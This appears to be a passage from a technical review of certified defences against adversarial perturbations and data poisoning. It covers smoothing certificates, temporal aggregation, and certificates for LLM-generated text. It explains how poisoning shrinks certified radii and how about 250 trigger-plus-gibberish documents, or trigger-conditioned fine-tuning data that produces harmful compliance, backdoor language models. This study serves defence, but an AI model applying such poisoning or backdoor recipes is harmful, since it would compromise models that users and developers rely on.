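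Extra information helps only if the proof accounts for it correctly. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied defences that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the model is unsure, and count votes among the rest. If nine in ten copies are discarded and 90% of the rest are classified as "cat", only 9% of all copies are both kept and classified as "cat". The usual formula applies to the 9%. Using the 90% instead can give a false certificate, because an attack also changes which copies are kept.

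Khilji and colleagues proved that the vote among samples that survive the filter cannot by itself guarantee any positive radius. For one published filter on CIFAR-10, the incorrect calculation gave 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A valid calculation gave 32%, compared with 39% for the same network without a filter. They also attacked 128 images and changed the predicted label of 12 within the claimed radius. For a different filter, whose geometry they could bound, a better proof raised the number of images certified at radius 0.2 from 725 to 892 out of 2,000, compared with 948 for unfiltered smoothing.

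### What would settle the dispute

For test-time perturbations, the limits would clearly lie in the old certificates if someone used smoothing and a valid bound on the extra information to certify a useful share of ImageNet images against changes of 8 levels per pixel. Double sampling shows that no theorem forbids such a result, but the 0.02σ it guarantees is too small. Showing the opposite would require attacks that change the smoothed vote of real networks just outside the certified radius on most images.

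The lethal dose conjecture is harder to test on real data, because nobody knows the smallest n for a task like CIFAR-10. If a new defence beats partition aggregation, a supporter can answer that a more data-efficient learner must exist. Tasks where n can be calculated avoid this problem. The example with two medians suggests that the conjecture needs a different formula for inputs near a class boundary. A proof of the correct formula would show how much defences that train on all the data at once could still improve the guarantees.

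## Whether the certified attacks match real ones

A certificate covers only the attacks in its threat model, so its practical value depends on what real attackers do. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, and that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They write mainly about test-time perturbations, but much of their argument also applies to poisoning.

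### The critics' case and the replies

Cullen and colleagues' central objection is that an attacked input can have a certificate too. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by a distance of 1.5, and a smoothed model then classifies it as a dog with a certified radius of 0.4. The certificate is valid, because every image within 0.4 of the altered one also gets the label "dog". But a user who sees only the label and the radius cannot tell this image from a real photograph of a dog. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate provides reliable information.

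That goes too far if the user knows a limit on the attack. If no attacker can change an image by more than 0.4, the original image lies within 0.4 of the one received and gets the same label, so the attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who is known to stay within the radius. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone knows such a limit. Usually nobody does for images from the open internet or for natural distribution shifts.

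Certificates may also help attackers. An attacker who knows that the radius is 0.4 can skip smaller changes and start searching beyond it, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing radii only to trusted users. A defender can reply that the proof already assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. Publishing the radius can save the attacker effort in finding larger changes that work, but it cannot make an attack within the radius succeed. Hiding the radius also gives little protection if the attacker can compute it from a copy of the model.

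A third argument is that attackers can choose a kind of change that the certificate measures badly. For an ImageNet image, a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 2 covers changing every pixel value by only about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. Rotating the image slightly can change many pixels by far more, though a person would hardly notice. Defenders can use certificates for other kinds of change, such as Kumar and colleagues' certificate for colour shifts, but each covers only its own kind. Certificates that count poisoned examples, rather than measure the size of each change, avoid this problem.

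Cullen and colleagues also warn of "security theater", in which a certificate makes people feel safe without making them much safer. They argue that a partial guarantee may do harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, but give no evidence about people who use certified models.

### What researchers test

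The hardest complaint to answer is about testing. Cullen and colleagues point out that most certification research uses a few standard image collections and seldom compares how much computation different methods need. A radius of 2 also means little to a user who does not know how far apart the images in a data set usually are.

Research on heuristic defences has similar problems. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet collection, and few reported running times. Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Certificates have an advantage here because their proofs cover such attackers automatically.

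Their disadvantage is that they cover only small attacks. The most common tests in these papers poison 1% or 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 would be 500 or 2,500 images. The best median certificate from partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions or deletions. Even if 1,000 models voted unanimously, the certificate would cover only 500 insertions or deletions, or 250 replaced images.

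Heuristic defences do not reliably fill this gap. Abad and colleagues retested 16 of them against five attacks. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, reduced the attacks' success rate to about 1% while keeping useful accuracy. The others either left the backdoor working or made the model too inaccurate to be useful.

### Poison that shrinks test-time certificates

A test-time certificate applies to a particular trained model, regardless of how it was trained. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker can exploit this by poisoning the training data so that the trained model has much smaller certified radii.

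In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker altered every training image of a ship, about a tenth of the data. No pixel value changed by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all labels stayed correct. To find the most harmful changes, the attacker repeatedly trained a model on the altered images, estimated its average certified radius on other images of ships, and adjusted the alterations to lower that average. The vote in randomized smoothing jumps when a prediction flips, which makes it hard to improve the alterations gradually, so the attacker used averaged class scores instead.

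Mehra and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the poisoned data and used Cohen and colleagues' procedure to certify 500 clean test images of ships. The average certified radius below counts misclassified images as zero. The MACER training method rewards larger radii, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to mislead the smoothed model. Every row uses noise with σ = 0.25.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Correct and certified, clean data | Correct and certified, poisoned data |
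|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

Across all noise levels on this data set and MNIST, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Blending a faint copy of another image into each ship image, under the same per-pixel limit, had little effect, so the damage came from the careful choice of changes rather than their size.

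The smoothing theorem still holds under poisoning. Poisoning produces a different model with less decisive votes, and the theorem correctly gives that model smaller radii. Mehra and colleagues confirmed this by attacking the smoothed models directly. With Gaussian noise training, poisoning reduced the average change needed to alter a prediction on a ship image from 1.75 to 0.13.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of two classes. If the averages are 0 and 4, the boundary is at 2. If the attacker moves every training point in the first class by 1, away from the second class, the first class's average becomes −1 and the boundary moves to 1.5. Test points from the first class have not moved, so the boundary is now 0.5 closer to most of them and their certified radii shrink by 0.5. Moving a tenth of that class's training points ten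 times as far has the same effect.

In a smaller attack, Mehra and colleagues altered 500 bird images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to weaken the certificate for one chosen test image at a time. Over five test images, the average certified radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. Ruling out this attack would require a certificate that covers changes to the training data and the test image together. In the rough calculation for private training on CIFAR-10, a 90% vote covered only 26 additions or removals, or 13 altered images, even with no change to the test image.

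Mehra and colleagues also describe an attack by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein that doesn't require poisoned training data. It changes a test image by a large amount, by the certificate's measure, so that a robust classifier gives the wrong label and certifies it.

### Counting months instead of examples

For poisoning, the usual limit is the number of changed examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object that this number often says little about an attacker's effort. Someone who can post one false article online can usually post a thousand, and one person can pose as many users. It is much harder to have started earlier. They therefore measure an attack by two lengths of time:

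- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples. The main assumption is that the attacker cannot backdate anything. A publication date on the attacker's own website would not be reliable, but a defender who collects data continuously can use the date each item first appeared.

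The defence, temporal aggregation, resembles partition aggregation but divides the data by date. In the simplest version, the defender trains one model on each month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. If an attack began eight months ago, it can affect only the last eight models. Suppose 12 of the 16 older models vote for one class and four for another. Even if all eight newer models vote for the second class, the result is a 12–12 tie, and the first class still wins if the tie-break rule favours it.

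If the guarantee assumes a limit on how long the attack lasted, the defender has to check every possible starting month, because the attack may have ended long ago. Training each model on more than one month of data weakens this guarantee. A six-month attack can affect six of the 24 models if each learns from one month, but 17 if each learns from the previous 12 months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on classifying 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they certified a sizable share of predictions against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, and against attacks that lasted up to 6–9 months. An average month had about 2,700 headlines, so an eight-month attack could replace more than 21,000 headlines and add any number of new ones.

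This protection requires almost no extra training for a company that already updates its model every month, because it can keep the old models. However, old models contain less information about current events. A model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. The 24 votes also cannot certify anything against an attack that began more than a year ago. If the attacker posts only a few articles, though, the same vote also gives the usual certificate against a limited number of poisoned examples.

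### Attackers who react during training

Some models learn continuously, for instance from users' ratings of their answers. An attacker can watch how the model changes and choose each false rating accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies simple learners against this kind of attack.

An attacker who adapts during the attack gains no advantage against a vote over monthly models, as long as the clean data stay the same, because the certificate already covers any content the attacker might insert. Adapting can help when a single model keeps updating, since each poisoned example can build on the damage from earlier ones. In the threat model of Bose and colleagues, each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker knows the model's current parameters when choosing the poisoned example.

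Their certificate is an upper limit on the model's average loss over a long run. The proof uses a function λ of the parameters. Suppose that, for any parameters and any poisoned example, the current loss plus the expected change in λ is at most c. Over many steps, the changes in λ add up to the difference between its last and first values. If λ is bounded, that difference becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run, so the average loss is at most c. Every suitable λ gives a valid limit, and the defender searches for the one that gives the lowest.

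Bose and colleagues made this search practical for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers that separate two image classes, and a linear model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, with 1–5% of the examples poisoned. Every attack they tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. The calculation needs the distribution of clean data, so it is mainly useful for choosing settings such as the learning rate before training starts. The method does not certify individual predictions and has not yet been extended to deep networks.

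### How much poison a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint study in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained most of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens.

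Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

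Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments do not show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish might also require more poisoned documents.

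This result means that a certificate against this threat is better stated as a number of examples than as a percentage of the data. Ghitu and Wicker's median certificate for choosing external tools covers 249 changes among 50,000 fine-tuning examples, or 0.5%. That percentage is about 3,000 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, but 249 is one fewer than the number of poisoned examples in that data. The certificate also covers only fine-tuning data, and a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect all 500 votes.

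Partition aggregation needs at least 500 models, each trained on a separate piece of the pretraining data, to certify a prediction against 250 added documents. If the size of each piece stays the same, more data means more pieces, and the vote can certify predictions against larger attacks. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack an ordinarily trained model does not grow with the data, so the advantage of voting should increase as the dataset grows.

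Real attacks on such a vote might also need far more poison than the certificate assumes. The proof assumes that one document can control a model, but 100 documents were not enough to plant this backdoor in any of the models tested. If each model took 250, an attacker would need about 62,500 documents to control half of the 500 votes. That is still only 0.04% of 260 billion tokens, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining set by editing Wikipedia. Models trained on small pieces of the data might also be easier to poison than the ones tested.

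### What it means to certify generated text

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees for generated text. Stability means that no allowed attack can change any of the text's tokens, and validity means that no allowed attack can produce a particular harmful text. For example, if a user asks how to clean a worktop, it is harmless if poisoned data changes the opening from "You should" to "To sanitize", but harmful if it leads the model to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

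Stability can be certified one token at a time. All the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and vote again. Suppose each of the first ten votes is safe against three changed examples. With three changes, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second token after the same text as before, and that vote is safe too. The same reasoning applies to the remaining tokens, so the certificate for the sequence is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

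To certify validity, the defender gives the models the beginning of a harmful reply, as if they had already written it, and calculates how many changes an attacker would need to make the reply's next token win the models' vote. The attacker's best strategy is to take votes from whichever token is leading until the harmful token is ahead.

In the experiments on human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 copies of each of three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models under a plain vote.

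| Guarantee | 1 changed example | 5 changed examples | 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Average length that cannot change | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Harmful first token cannot be forced | 100% of prompts | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length before a harmful reply can be forced | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 | 8–9 |

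A run-off between the two leading tokens improved stability. Against nine changes, it certified the first token for 42–62% of prompts, but the average stable length was about one token, which is too short for a sentence.

Ghitu and Wicker report much higher figures for a collective certificate over many prompts. For Gemma2-2B, one of the three models, they report that it protects the first token on 95.5% of prompts against nine changes. That is too high to be a valid guarantee. Their separate certificates show that, in the worst case, seven changes can force the harmful token on 34% of prompts. An attacker who controlled nine of the 20 copies, even nine picked at random, would succeed on most of those prompts. The published formula reverses the text's rule for which copies an attacker can exploit, which may explain the error.

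Validity also depends on a list of harmful outputs. Blocking one dangerous sentence does not block another sentence with the same meaning, so the defender has to check each version. The guarantee is more useful when the possible outputs are few enough to list easily, as with the 150 tools, where Ghitu and Wicker treated every tool except the correct one as harmful.

A strong certificate also doesn't necessarily mean that the text is good. When the copies voted on five tokens at a time, later parts of a reply were often more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the copies tended to default to the same stock refusals, especially when each had little training data.

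### The cost of many training runs

Training many fine-tuned copies doesn't have to take more compute than training one model. The preference experiments used the same total number of steps for both: 5,000 for a single model trained on all the data, and 250 for each of 20 copies trained on separate pieces of it. Training the 500 copies for choosing tools took less than two hours on one GPU. Training changes only a small set of weights added to each copy, which keeps training and storage manageable.

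Most of the extra computation comes after training, because every copy has to run for every response. Training only the last three layers made the 500-copy system about six times faster, since the copies could share the computation of the earlier layers. But it lowered tool-choice accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median certificate from 249 changes to 163.

The compute needed for pretraining depends on how good each model has to be. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on its 260 billion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10²² operations, or 14,000 hours on a GPU that completes 400 trillion operations per second. The table compares three ways to pretrain the 500 models needed to cover 250 poisoned documents.

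| Plan | Tokens per model | Total training computation | Computation per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 models of 13 billion parameters, sharing the original data | 520 million | Same as one model | 500 times as much |
| 500 models of 26 million parameters, sharing the original data | 520 million | 1/500 as much | About the same |
| 500 models of 13 billion parameters, each with a full data set | 260 billion | 500 times as much | 500 times as much |

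The models in the first two plans would be feasible to train but poor. In the first plan, each model gets one token for every 25 parameters instead of the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the second, the models have the usual ratio of data to parameters, but each is less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the poisoning study. Weak models would also disagree more often, and the certificate would not reach 250 documents without a nearly unanimous vote.

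The third plan preserves each model's quality. It would take about seven million GPU-hours, or a month on 10,000 GPUs, which a large company could manage. Data is a bigger obstacle, because the 500 models would need 130 trillion tokens with no document shared between them. Without that separation, a document copied onto many websites could reach many of the models, and the defender would have to count each copy as a separate poisoned example.
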